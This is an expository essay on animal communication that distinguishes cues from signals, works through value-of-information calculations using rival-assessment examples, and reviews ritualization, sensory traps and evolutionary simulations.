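# Cues and signals, and the value of information that senders cannot shape

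## What makes a trait a signal and what makes it a cue

In the study of animal communication, a signal is a trait that evolved because of its effect on those who perceive it, and a cue is a trait that informs them without having evolved to do so. When a mouse looking for food in the dark rustles the grass, an owl uses the sound to find it. The rustle is a cue because it is a by-product of foraging, and the mouse would do better without it. A dog that bares its teeth at a rival is giving a signal. The display evolved as a threat, and it works because rivals evolved to heed it. The owl and the rival both gain information and act on it, but the rustle and the display exist for different reasons.

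That reason matters to a receiver. Selection shaped the bared teeth for their effect on rivals, and a dog may gain from a rival's retreat whether or not it would have bitten. Selection did not shape the rustle for its effect on receivers. A cue may therefore deserve more trust than a signal, but that depends on exactly what "cue" means, which biologists have not made clear. *Introduction* (Stegmann, 2013), a primer on the field, quotes the zoologist Marian Dawkins's 1995 complaint that the confusion over terms had reached "monumental proportions".

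### Three conditions

Much later work starts from the definition in John Maynard Smith and David Harper's *Animal Signals* (2003). The book defines a signal as any act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and is "effective because the receiver's response has also evolved".

On its own, the requirement that a trait affect behaviour excludes almost nothing, because it rules out only traits that no other organism reacts to. The rustle, a shove and the sprint of a hare chased by a fox all meet it.

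The requirement that the trait evolved because of its effect does most of the work. It removes the rustle, since mice did not evolve to rustle in order to bring owls. It also removes the hare, which is a harder case, because speed really is an adaptation against predators and really does change what the fox does: sooner or later the fox gives up. But fast hares left more young because they got away, and they would have got away just as well from a fox that never gave up at all. The hare simply outruns the fox. (If foxes have in turn evolved to break off hopeless chases, then the hare's pace is a cue to them.)

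Pushing may well have evolved because it shifts rivals, so it meets both requirements so far. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, uses pushing to show why the definition must also include the receiver's side. The pushed animal has no adaptation for moving in response to a push and moves just as an inanimate object would.

The definition asks nothing about intentions. It concerns selective history only, so a plant can signal to a bee with the colour of its flowers. Smit sets out the resulting classes in a table adapted from Scott-Phillips, a theorist who tightened Maynard Smith and Harper's wording in 2008. With examples added, it looks like this:

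| | Did the sender's act evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to be affected by the act? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog's bared teeth |
| Cue | No | Yes | A mouse's rustle, heard by an owl |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

As a technical term, coercion covers gentler acts as well as force. Smit's example is a female bird that likes red because the seeds she eats are red. A male who grows red feathers, or decorates his nest with red objects, gets a response that evolved for feeding. His act evolved to affect her, but her response did not evolve to be affected by his act, so at the outset his act is coercion and belongs in the bottom row with the push.

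Guppies pose a problem for the definition, as Carazo and Font (2010) point out in *Putting information back into biological communication*. Females prefer males with large, strongly orange spots. The preference seems to have evolved for finding nutritious orange fruit, but it also benefits females when they choose mates, because the orange depends on how well a male forages and how many parasites he carries. If females benefited from responding to the spots from the start, selection never had reason to change the response, so on a strict reading of the definition the spots never become signals. They remain classified as coercion, which is odd for an honest advertisement. Carazo and Font attribute the problem to wording that conflates what a trait did in the past with what it does now. Under their own definition, a trait can count as a signal if selection maintains it for its effect, however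 it originated.

The labels "signal" and "cue" apply to features of a display rather than to the whole display, so one display can contain both. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal. But the click rate rises with the snake's body temperature, and the pitch varies with its size. Stegmann describes an experiment in which researchers played recorded rattles to California ground squirrels and counted how often the squirrels flagged their tails over the next two minutes. They flagged more to rattles than to plain tones, and more to the rattles of warm snakes than to those of cold ones. Warm snakes are more agile and so more dangerous, and the squirrels were responding to a cue to that danger contained in the warning signal.

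### Hasson's objection

While preparing the book, Maynard Smith asked several people in the field for help with its terms. One of them, the biologist Oren Hasson, replied in July 2000 and has put the reply on his website. In *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, Hasson objects that Maynard Smith's definition at the time, which had no clause about the receiver, included "pushing and shoving", so Maynard Smith had to exclude such cases one at a time. Under Hasson's own definition, a signal evolves because it changes the receiver's knowledge and, through that, the receiver's behaviour. Knowledge here means the values an individual assigns to the things its decisions depend on, together with how uncertain it is about them. A shove is not a signal under this definition because it moves an animal directly, without acting through those estimates.

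The book instead closed the gap through the evolution of the response. Both remedies give the same result for the shove but differ in other cases. Hasson's allows for a signal that produces no visible reaction, such as one that only makes the receiver more certain of what it already believed. It also seems to allow for the guppy's spots, since it doesn't depend on how the female's response arose. Hasson also objected to Maynard Smith's draft definition of a cue as any feature of the world, animate or inanimate, that an animal can use to guide its future actions. Including dark clouds is harmless, but Hasson noticed that the definition also includes every signal.

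The disagreements between Hasson and Maynard Smith seem minor, and Hasson later wrote that none of them was truly fundamental.

However, his version relies on a notion of what receivers know, which one school of biologists would like to do without altogether.

### Information or influence

Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, argue that talk of information has harmed the field. They write that biologists define signals as carriers of encoded information without saying what information or encoding is. When pressed, biologists cite Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, but in that theory information is only a statistical relation, not content that passes from sender to receiver. One event carries information about another if observing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. And since nobody has said how to check a trait for encoded information,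 no observation could refute the claim that a trait is a signal. Owren and colleagues would instead define signalling, without reference to information, as the use of specialised features or behaviour to influence others.

Owren and colleagues' best example is the male túngara frog, which calls with a whine that is enough to attract females and sometimes adds a short "chuck" that attracts them more. Females of related species also prefer calls with chucks, although their own males never make them. One of the two organs in the female's inner ear is most sensitive close to the frequency where the chuck is strongest. On this account, the sensitivity most likely came first and males came to exploit it, without the chuck carrying any message about male quality. Stegmann notes that later work has both added to this account and challenged it. Owren and colleagues also argue that a shared code would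 require sender and receiver to have cooperated in building it, which is a strange assumption about animals whose interests so often conflict.

Font and Carazo (2010), in *Animals in translation*, agree that senders do not set out to inform anyone and probably encode no messages. But they argue that a theory based only on the sender's influence cannot explain why receivers keep responding. They propose that senders obtain effects from the exchange and receivers obtain information. A calling male frog gains because females come to him. The females gain because his call reveals his location, his species and perhaps his size. He cannot attract them without revealing this. In their other paper, they call communication a trade of information for effects, and they restrict "information" to whatever correlates with the signal and makes responding worthwhile for the receiver.

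Deception provides a good argument for defining signals in terms of information. A domestic cock sometimes gives his food call when he has no food, and hens come to it just as they come to a true one. Because the hens respond the same way to both, explaining what is wrong with the false call requires mentioning the food, and therefore what the call normally correlates with. Owren and colleagues can reply that receivers need not benefit overall. Sensory systems serve many purposes at once, removing a weakness may do more harm than leaving it, and lasting systems in which receivers lose a little are probably common. But they also doubt that a system that strongly exploits its receivers would last, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, found no consensus on the role of information and adopted Carazo and Font's definition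 for their encyclopedia entry.

The dispute hardly affects cues. An owl can use a rustle to find a mouse because rustles correlate with mice, though the mouse encodes nothing for the owl. Owren and colleagues do not object to information in the sense of correlation. They give the example that larger frogs tend to have larger larynges, which vibrate more slowly, so deeper croaks tend to come from larger frogs. The receiver must also have some grasp of the correlation, whether learned or inherited. Stegmann points out that without it, a receiver can infer nothing from what it perceives.

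### Three tests

*The Indexical Voice* contrasts cues, as information that senders give off, with signals, as information that they give. The phrase suggests that a cue leaks out whether the sender likes it or not. Yet the paper's own example of a cue is a loud voice, which may go with health or strength, and anyone with a working throat can raise their voice. The word "cue" runs together three questions that have separate answers:

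1. Origin: did the trait arise because of its effect on receivers?
2. Current selection: does selection now favour the trait for its effect on receivers?
3. Sender's control: can the sender change the trait while leaving the fact it reveals as it was?

The test of origin is the hardest to apply. A dog's ancestors drew back their lips in order to bite, so bared teeth fail the test even though they are now a signal. Biologists use the term ritualization for this process, in which selection turns an incidental cue into a signal. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* simulates a similar change, in which the timing of an agent's return to the nest began as an unselected cue and became a signal of where food lay. Researchers can watch this happen in a simulation, but for living animals the record is usually missing. Many fish and lizards, for example, turn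 side-on to a rival in a contest. The posture may have started as a blend of movements towards attack and escape, which rivals learned to read, or it may have started because a broadside view looks bigger and rivals already shrank from big things. Font and Carazo describe both possibilities and acknowledge that in most cases there will not be enough evidence to choose between them.

Current selection is easier to study than origin, because one can ask what the sender would lose if receivers stopped responding. A dog would have to fight more often if its rivals ignored its bared teeth, whereas a mouse would live longer if owls could not hear it. A trait that evolved as a signal may no longer be maintained as one, and a trait that evolved for another reason may now be maintained partly or wholly because of its effect on receivers. Bats evolved echolocation to navigate and find prey, but *Metabolic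 costs of bat echolocation in a non-foraging context support a role in communication* presents evidence that they also use it to communicate. Receivers can also exert selection on a cue, and this can weaken the cue as well as strengthen it, as when owls presumably favour quiet mice.

Whether a sender can alter a trait without changing the fact it indicates is a separate question, and the one that bears most directly on trust. A frog could deepen its croak by growing, but the croak would still indicate its size accurately. A mouse that treads softly is still there, so its rustle is a cue that it can alter. Hasson recalls a story from Jane Goodall about a young chimpanzee who spotted a banana that the others had missed. He walked purposefully into the forest, the others slowly followed, and once they were gone he went back and got it. Walking off was a cue because it did not evolve to tell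 other chimpanzees that it is time to go, but he could still fake it.

Some cues seem to be beyond the sender's control. *Emotional expression in human odour* suggests that the smell of a frightened person may come from microbes acting on the breakdown products of stress hormones. If so, a person could hardly produce the smell without being stressed, or strengthen it when only slightly afraid, and its strength would probably match the strength of the fear. The smell would be trustworthy because of this chemistry, since being a cue would not be enough to make it so.

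Signals also vary in how easily they can be faked. A cock can give his food call when there is no food. An index is at the other extreme because it is physically tied to the quality it shows. It passes the test of current selection, so it is a signal, but it is very hard to fake. A receiver may therefore do better to trust an index than a cue that can be altered.

How reliably a display reflects a quality depends on what exactly is constrained, and Hasson also disagreed with Maynard Smith about how to name the different cases. He kept the word "index" for displays from which every individual gains, such as a cat arching its back, and used "amplifier" for displays that only make an existing quality easier to see. Fanning the tail is an amplifier because it makes the tail's condition easier to see, whether good or poor. The 2003 book called both kinds of display indices. A review in *Science*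 objected, and Hasson reports in *Animal Signals*, a page of recollections, that Harper granted in 2006 that the broad usage had not brought the order he and Maynard Smith intended. The broad usage is still convenient if one remembers Hasson's distinction. An amplifier is reliable from the first animal that performs it, but an arched back is not, because physics limits the largest outline a cat can show without forcing the cat to show it. The first small cat to arch its back looked bigger than it was, and rivals' estimates became accurate again only when every cat arched its back.

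## What a cue is worth to the one who reads it

An owl that hears a rustle gains from it only if the sound changes where the owl strikes. The value of information measures this gain: how much better a receiver does on average by deciding after an observation than by deciding without it. To calculate it, find the best action for each possible observation and average the expected payoffs of those actions, counting each observation in proportion to how often it occurs. Then subtract the expected payoff of the action that would be best without any observation:

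V = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here x is an observation, a is an action and u(a) is that action's payoff. Cues and signals enter the formula in the same way, but they differ once senders respond to what receivers do.

### A rival's footfalls

Suppose an animal hears a rival approaching in the dark and has to attack or retreat. The rival is strong with probability 0.4. The animal gains 4 if it attacks a weak rival, loses 6 if it attacks a strong one, and gets 0 if it retreats. Without more information, attacking yields an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as retreating.

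80% of strong rivals and 20% of weak ones have heavy footfalls. The table gives the probability of each combination of strength and footfall, and what attacking would add to the average payoff.

| Footfalls | Strong rival | Weak rival | Payoff added by attacking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 × 4 − 0.32 × 6 = −1.44 | Retreat |
| Light | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.48 × 4 − 0.08 × 6 = 1.44 | Attack |

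An animal that attacks only when a rival's footfalls are light gains an average of 1.44 per encounter, so the footfalls are worth 1.44. They are an imperfect guide to the rival's strength. If the animal knew each rival's strength for certain, it would attack every weak rival and no strong one, and that knowledge would be worth 2.4.

An observation can be informative and still be worth nothing. If only one rival in ten were strong, always attacking would yield 3 on average. Hearing heavy footfalls would raise the probability that the rival is strong from 0.1 to about 0.31, but attacking is the better choice as long as that probability is below 0.4. The animal would therefore attack whatever it heard, so the footfalls would be worth 0.

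With the original numbers, suppose rivals can also give a call that means "I am strong", and that calling takes no effort and carries no risk. If only strong rivals called, the call would be worth the full 2.4. But a weak rival could then escape attack by calling, so weak rivals would benefit from calling too. Once they all call, the animal hears the same call from every rival, its estimate stays at 0.4, and the call is worth 0.

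Weak rivals would also like to sound heavy. Suppose a fraction f of the weak rivals that would otherwise sound light start faking heavy footfalls. Attacking rivals that sound light is then worth 1.92(1 − f) − 0.48. The 0.48 is the loss from attacking the few strong rivals that sound light, which faking doesn't reduce. At f = 0.5 the footfalls are worth 0.48, a third of their original value, and at f = 0.75 they are worth nothing.

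Above 0.75 the formula gives a negative number, which is what an animal would get if it kept to its old rule. If every weak rival faked, the only light footfalls would come from strong rivals, and the animal would be attacking exactly the wrong ones. An animal that knew how common faking was would do the opposite and attack on heavy footfalls, which would pay 0.48 at f = 1. But then weak rivals would do better to stop faking. So if faking is free and both sides adjust, f should settle around 0.75, where the footfalls have no value at all. They keep some value only if something, such as a lack of weight to stamp with, prevents more than a quarter of the light-sounding weak rivals from faking. (An animal with finer choices than attack and retreat would also have to decide how much weight to give footfalls that some rivals can fake.)

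### Why free information cannot hurt

An animal that knows how common faking is can never do worse by listening. The same is true of any free observation of a process that does not react to being observed. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms goes through it step by step in *The Value of Knowledge*. Without the observation, a receiver adds up each action's payoffs across all the possible observations and picks the action with the largest total. With the observation, it picks the best action in each case and then adds up the payoffs. The second total can't be smaller, because the receiver could still pick the same action in every case.

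In the rival example, attacking adds −1.44 on heavy footfalls and 1.44 on light ones, so an animal that must choose one action for both gets 0 whether it attacks or retreats. An animal that can choose after hearing the footfalls retreats from heavy ones and attacks on light ones, for a total of 1.44.

Ramsey proved before Good that free information is worth having in expectation. His proof is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note from the 1920s published long after his death.

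Skyrms spells out the proof's conditions. Making the observation must not change the facts that matter, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to check that it is dry and so can't use it when he needs it. The receiver must also expect to draw the right conclusion from what it observes and then to act on it. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem also covers inconclusive observations, such as a faint sound that may only make a strong rival somewhat more likely.

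The theorem also depends on how the receiver evaluates its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence for, so it recommends taking the closed box alone. If the predictor first offers a free look inside the closed box, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who look, Skyrms thinks a follower of this theory would presumably refuse. After looking, the chooser would take both boxes whatever was inside, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Good's theorem fails here, although it holds in the more standard decision theory that Good used.

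Good's result compares having an observation with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one observation is better than another for every purpose. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treated an experiment as any observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in any decision problem, it lets a decision maker achieve anything the other does. This is true whenever randomly scrambling the results of the first experiment could produce the second, which statisticians call garbling. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, someone with the better observation can scramble it to imitate someone with the worse one, but no one can unscramble the worse one. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent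 Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Wind is a garbling of this kind. If it makes the animal mistake heavy footfalls for light, or light for heavy, a quarter of the time, the value of hearing them drops from 1.44 to 0.72. No change in the payoffs or in the share of strong rivals could make footfalls heard in wind more useful than clear ones.

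Wind affects strong and weak rivals alike, but only weak rivals fake, so faking depends on the very fact the animal wants to know. If every weak rival fakes, only strong rivals sound light, so light footfalls prove that a rival is strong, which honest footfalls never could. When 40% of rivals are strong, honest footfalls are worth 1.44 and fully faked ones 0.48. When 10% are strong, honest footfalls are worth nothing, but fully faked ones are worth 0.12 because the animal can avoid the few rivals that sound light. Neither is better for every purpose, so Blackwell's ordering does not rank them.

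### When the source reacts

Good's guarantee depends on the facts staying the same whether or not the receiver looks. If the information comes from another agent who knows that the receiver looks, that agent may act differently, and the receiver may end up worse off than if it had stayed ignorant.

In a simple example, half of territory owners are strong and half are weak, and each owner knows its own strength. If an owner keeps a neighbour out, both get 0. If it lets the neighbour in to hunt, the neighbour can either cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or try to seize the territory. A neighbour that tries to seize a weak owner's territory gains 6 and the owner loses 6, but if the owner is strong, the neighbour loses 4.

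If the neighbour can't tell strong owners from weak ones, it would average 1 by seizing and 2 by cooperating, so it cooperates and every owner lets it in. If it can secretly tell them apart, it seizes from weak owners, cooperates with strong ones and averages 4. If the owners know it can tell, the weak ones keep it out, so it gets 2 from the strong half and nothing from the rest, an average of 1. Being able to tell owners apart therefore raises the neighbour's average by 2 if the owners don't know about it and lowers it by 1 if they do.

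The neighbour could still ignore what it sees and cooperate with everyone, the option Good's proof relies on. But weak owners have no reason to believe it will, because once inside it would do better to seize.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information given to one player can help everyone, help only that player, help only the other player or harm both. They exempt only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and only under certain conditions. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that a game may have several stable outcomes, and that changing what a player can observe may change how many there are. It then isn't clear which outcomes to compare before and after the change, so the value of the information may not be well defined.

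People seem to understand that not knowing something can help them. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), subjects could learn at no cost which game they were about to play, and the other player found out whether they had chosen to. Subjects recognised that staying ignorant could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their tendency to decline the information fitted the predictions for rational players.

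### Noble's model of signals and interests

The rival's effortless call failed because weak rivals gained by giving it. In 1984 John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted that conflicting interests between sender and receiver would lead to an arms race, in which senders put ever more effort into signals to persuade ever more sceptical receivers. Where interests coincide, they expected quiet signals that take little effort, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) uses a model to test both predictions.

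In Noble's basic game, a hidden state is high or low with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. A high state might mean the sender has found food. The sender can signal and the receiver can respond, each at a cost. If the state is high and the receiver responds, each side gets a payoff, which may be positive or negative. If the state is low, the sender doesn't care what the receiver does. Interests conflict when one payoff is positive and the other negative, as when the sender loses by sharing food and the receiver gains.

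Honest signalling is stable only if each side's payoff exceeds its own cost. Noble checked this by simulating evolution in populations of 100 individuals over 500 generations. The simulations kept both costs at 1 and tried every whole-number combination of the two payoffs from −5 to 5, with 25 runs of each. Whether populations started out honest or with no signals, no communication survived where interests conflicted.

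Shared interests were not always enough for signals to develop, either. When the receiver's payoff was above 2, populations that started without signals never developed them, because receivers did well enough by responding every time. With a payoff of 5, a receiver averages 1.5 by always responding and 2 by responding only to an honest signal, so the signal would be worth 0.5 to it. But a sender that already gets a response every time would only lower its own payoff by sending a signal.

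Noble then let signals vary continuously in cost. This still did not produce the arms race that Krebs and Dawkins had predicted, though brief episodes of communication appeared on the border of conflict. Costly signals evolved where the sender gained a lot and the receiver barely gained, and less costly ones evolved where both gained a lot. Noble suggests that chicks should beg more loudly to fathers than to mothers, since a father who may not be the real parent gains less by feeding them.

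Conflict and communication did coexist in two variants. In one, receivers had some other reason to respond easily, such as using the same senses to find food. Senders exploited this, much as male túngara frogs may exploit an older sensitivity in the female's ear. In the other, receivers evolved ten times more slowly than senders. Both variants produced signals that benefited senders and harmed receivers. They also produced the most costly signals, as Krebs and Dawkins had expected. The fact that a receiver responds to a signal is therefore weak evidence that the receiver benefits from it.

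The rival's call is closest to another variant, in which the sender wants a response whatever the state. In that variant, communication almost completely broke down, and receivers settled on always responding or never responding. Noble could restore it by making senders lose five times as much as usual when they signalled in the low state. The handicap principle uses the same idea, that a signal can stay honest if those who would give it falsely lose more by giving it.

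Noble also admits that the model's definition of conflict may be too simple. Even when both sides gain from a response in the high state, the sender would do best with a receiver that always responds, because it could then avoid the cost of signalling. The receiver would do best with a sender that is always honest. By that standard their interests conflict, yet honest signalling evolved. For the receiver, what matters is whether the sender gains by producing a false response and how much the attempt costs, rather than whether their interests agree in general.

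### When a signal is worth more than a cue

When a sender has no reason to mislead, a signal can be worth far more than any cue, because it can convey facts that leave no trace a receiver could perceive. Suppose nectar worth 10 to a colony lies in one of ten directions, and a bee has time to search only one. Guessing yields 1 on average. The smell of nectar on a returning bee shows that there is food somewhere, but it doesn't help the others choose a direction, so it is worth nothing if they were going to search anyway. An honest report of the direction raises the yield from 1 to 10, so it is worth 9. Foraging honeybees do tell their hive-mates the direction and distance of nectar, and because they are close relatives, each gains when the others find it.

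Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for at least three kinds of predator, and the leopard call sends other monkeys up into the trees. The sight of a monkey running would be a cue to danger, but it might not show which predator is near, and the right escape depends on the predator. Calling can draw the predator's attention to the caller, but in some species kinship helps explain why animals still give honest alarms. Noble cites a study of Belding's ground squirrels in which most alarm calls came from females living among their relatives. A caller that saves its relatives helps pass on the genes they share, even if it puts itself at risk.

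A call can be worth more than a cue even when the two animals' interests don't fully coincide. The rival's call was worth 2.4 when only strong rivals gave it. If calling lowered the payoff of weak rivals more than that of strong ones, as in Noble's last variant, some weak rivals might stay silent. If a fraction g of weak rivals call, the call is worth 2.4(1 − g), because the animal can still attack the ones that stay silent. That is more than the 1.44 it gets from honest footfalls as long as fewer than 40% of weak rivals call.

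## How a cue becomes a signal when the sender gains

A dog has to draw back its lips before it can bite, so bared teeth were a cue to an attack before they became a threat signal. A rival that noticed them could get away unhurt. The dog gained too, because it won the quarrel without risking a fight. When a sender gains from the way receivers respond to a cue, selection starts to act on the cue because of that response, and ritualization, the evolution of the cue into a signal, can begin.

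### From a bite to a threat

The classic account of ritualization comes from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, reviews Tinbergen's papers of 1952 and 1964. Tinbergen noticed that many threats look like unfinished attacks. Birds point their bills at an opponent, fish open their mouths and many mammals bare their teeth, and each of these movements readies a weapon. Ethologists call them intention movements. An animal makes them because it can't bite without them, and they did not evolve to inform anyone.

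Tinbergen was more interested in movements that come from conflicting urges. A male stickleback courting a female zigzags towards and away from her. An animal torn between attacking and fleeing may attack a weaker bystander instead, or suddenly start to feed. These movements also go with a particular internal state, so an observer can use them to predict what the animal will do next.

If dogs regularly bare their teeth before biting, rivals that back away from bared teeth suffer fewer wounds than rivals that don't, and the response spreads. The bared teeth are still only a cue at this stage because, although the rivals' response has evolved, dogs draw back their lips no further than biting requires.

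The response nevertheless gives dogs a new way to get what they want. In *Animal signals: Mind reading and manipulation*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) call predicting another animal's behaviour mind-reading, and argue that it often opens the reader to manipulation. An animal whose senses are tuned to another gives that other animal "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". A dog with no inclination to fight can drive a rival away from a bone by drawing back its lips, but only if the rival responds to the sight of teeth.

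How a cue evolves depends on whether the sender gains from the receiver's response. Selection favours quieter mice, because a mouse loses when an owl hears it. A dog gains when a rival backs away, so selection favours dogs that bare their teeth sooner, wider and for longer than a bite requires. Tinbergen expected signals to become bigger, louder and brighter, because receivers notice such signals more easily, until the danger of attracting predators stops the growth. He also expected a species' signals to become less alike, so that receivers would not confuse them.

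Ritualised movements also become more uniform. *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences* quotes the zoologist Desmond Morris, who observed that a variable reaction must become constant in form to serve as a signal. He called the usual compromise between variety and constancy "typical intensity". A mildly annoyed dog and a furious one may then snarl in much the same way, so rivals recognise the snarl at once but learn less about how close the dog is to biting. Maynard Smith and Harper suggested that uniform displays evolve because they standardise competition, making rivals easier to compare, like runners over the same distance. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* objects that instincts with no role in signalling are just as stereotyped, so the uniformity of displays may not need its own explanation.

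The movement may also become separated from its original function. Schwark, Fuxjager and Schmidt (2022) explain in *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* that new circumstances then trigger the movement in place of the old ones. Biologists call this emancipation. A dog must still bare its teeth to bite, for example, but it can then also bare them when it is not about to bite. Emancipation therefore weakens the correlation that made the cue useful to receivers. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on animal communication, an emancipated signal may become highly elaborate and convey new information, or senders may use it to deceive.

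Males of two frog species wave a hind foot at rivals, and the two species may show this movement before and after emancipation. In *Micrixalus saxicola*, males often kick opponents off the rocks, and *Divergent Receiver Responses to Components of Multimodal Signals* suggests that the wave evolved from the kick. The researchers never saw *Staurois parvus* kick, yet its males wave more often and more conspicuously, and they seem to precede the wave with a call that draws attention to it. Two species are too few to establish the order of events. That would require a comparison across the frogs' family tree.

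In monkeys and apes, bared teeth became a different signal. *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* describes a monkey that looms over another to challenge its rank. If the second monkey reacts with a large defensive movement, the challenger can tell that it is stressed and unlikely to fight. If looking harmless prevents an attack, the second monkey gains by exaggerating its reaction. The human smile is widely thought to have evolved from a submissive display of this kind, in which the animal silently bares its teeth. Similar movements thus became a threat in one case and an appeasement in the other, depending on which response helped the sender.

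Tinbergen assumed that ritualized signals would be accurate, because he thought communication served "the welfare of the species". Most biologists gave up this assumption in the 1960s and 1970s, when they came to see selection as acting mainly on individuals and their genes. Without it, ritualization explains why a threat grows but not why it stays accurate. Noble illustrates the problem with a model by Maynard Smith, in which two dung-flies each wait for the other to abandon a dunghill. Both would save time by announcing how long they were prepared to wait, but the announcements would become worthless for the same reason as the rival's effortless call.

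### When the response comes first

Krebs and Dawkins thought that mind-reading often evolves before manipulation, but does not have to. A sender can also evolve to trigger a response that receivers already have for some other reason, as male túngara frogs may have done. If the sender does this by imitating what the receiver responds to, biologists call the imitation a sensory trap. Male lyrebirds, for example, mimic alarm calls, which keeps females from leaving the courtship arena. Bared teeth became a threat after rivals evolved to notice that dogs bare their teeth to bite. In a sensory trap, the receiver's response exists before the sender's trait evolves, so the trait need not correlate at first with anything the receiver would want to know about the sender.

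A trap can still turn into a useful signal, as in the well-studied case of the sea lamprey. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, describe how these fish swim up streams to spawn once and then die. The fish follow the smell of lamprey larvae to streams where young can thrive. One attractive component of the smell is the compound 3kPZS. Mature males release the same compound from their gills, and it draws mature females to their nests. In some other lampreys, the larvae release 3kPZS but males do not use it to attract females, which suggests that the response to larvae is older than males' use of the compound.

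A mature female has between a few days and a week to find a mate, and larvae live close to the spawning grounds, so following larvae instead of males could leave her without one. Earlier experiments showed that she avoids this by detecting a second compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release much less of it, and a mature female loses interest when there is at least as much PZS as 3kPZS. Fissette and colleagues asked whether migrating females, which are not yet ready to spawn, do the opposite and follow only larvae. Selection should have favoured this if males were misleading them.

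The researchers used a stretch of a Michigan river where an island divides the water into two channels. At night they pumped odours into one or both channels, released tagged females about 250 metres downstream, and recorded which channel each one entered. Of the 888 females released, 293 swam far enough to choose. Migrating females were attracted to a mixture with the larval ratio of the two compounds and to one with the male ratio. When both mixtures were offered at once, the females showed no significant preference, but only 31 chose a channel in that comparison, so the researchers could have missed a weak preference.

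With natural odours, however, migrating females preferred water that had held larvae to water that had held males, though they followed either smell when it was the only one. Fissette and colleagues suspect that other attractive substances in the larval smell explain this preference, but they grant that females might instead use an untested molecule to tell the two sources of 3kPZS apart.

If their interpretation is right, females evolved to recognise the male smell as a signal when looking for mates and kept the older response for migration. Keeping it probably does them little harm, since a stream full of males is usually a good place to spawn as well. The signal evolved differently in splitfin fish. Males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and it distracted females from real prey. Females became harder to attract, males evolved bolder bands, and females eventually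 stopped treating the pattern as food. The band takes substantial resources to produce, and females now seem to use it to judge a male's quality.

### Simulating the two routes

In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) compared the two routes in a simulation that began without signals. Agents lived on a grid with food in some places, and each had a light it could switch on. Inherited settings determined how often an agent used its light, whether it did so when on food, how often it moved, and whether it moved towards lights. Agents that ate more left more offspring. Each agent could see only the lights of agents with the same settings, so no agent could gain by luring others to an empty spot.

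Blythe and Scott-Phillips ran each version 500 times for 1,000 generations. When agents started with neither habit, communication never appeared, although it would have helped them all. An agent gains nothing by lighting up if no other agent approaches lights, and nothing by approaching lights that don't mark food. Communication could emerge when agents already lit up on food at the start, as in ritualization, or already moved towards lights, as in a sensory trap.

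Communication was more likely to emerge when lighting up came first. One reason was that, when approaching lights came first, mutations could produce agents that lit up away from food, which made the lights less informative. But a difference remained even after Blythe and Scott-Phillips made such mutations impossible. They traced it to how useful the missing half of the system was by itself. Moving about helps an agent find food even without lights, whereas a light is useless until others respond to it. When they adjusted the scores so that movement alone gave no advantage, the two routes became about equally likely. Ritualization seems to be the more likely route only where paying attention is worthwhile anyway, as it probably is for a dog that has other reasons to watch its rivals.

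People are an exception. In comparable laboratory games, pairs of players have invented signals without an existing habit to build on. Blythe and Scott-Phillips think people manage this because they can show one another that they are trying to communicate.

The simulation in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* shows ritualization in more detail. A sender and a receiver moved around a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food. The sender could emit a signal of any strength, but the receiver perceived it only when both were in the nest. Each pair's score was the share of time near the end of a trial that the receiver spent at the food site. The researchers evolved 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations.

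Receivers identified the site mostly by when the signal began, which depended on when the sender got back to the nest. When the researchers shifted the start of the signal, the evolved pairs' scores fell in 38 of the 40 populations. In 21 populations, receivers also used how long the signal lasted. The researchers had expected senders to indicate the site by the strength of the signal, but holding the strength constant made no significant difference to the pairs' scores.

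A sender that found food near the nest could return sooner, so its arrival time carried information about the food's location before any receiver used it. Receivers soon began to use it, and on average a population beat the best score possible without communication 1.4 generations after arrival times first varied with the food's location.

The researchers then forced senders to move at a fixed speed in one direction, so that arrival times were uninformative. Populations evolved to use the signal's strength instead, but communication took 42 times as many generations to appear. Their final scores were higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.47 for populations that used timing. Yet no population that began with timing ever switched to strength, probably because a change by senders or receivers alone would have disrupted the existing system. A cue can therefore speed up the evolution of a signal but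 also keep a species from evolving a better one.

This simulation leaves out part of ritualization. Dogs benefited from biting before rivals began watching their teeth, but the simulated senders scored only through their receivers, so returning to the nest had no separate function to lose.

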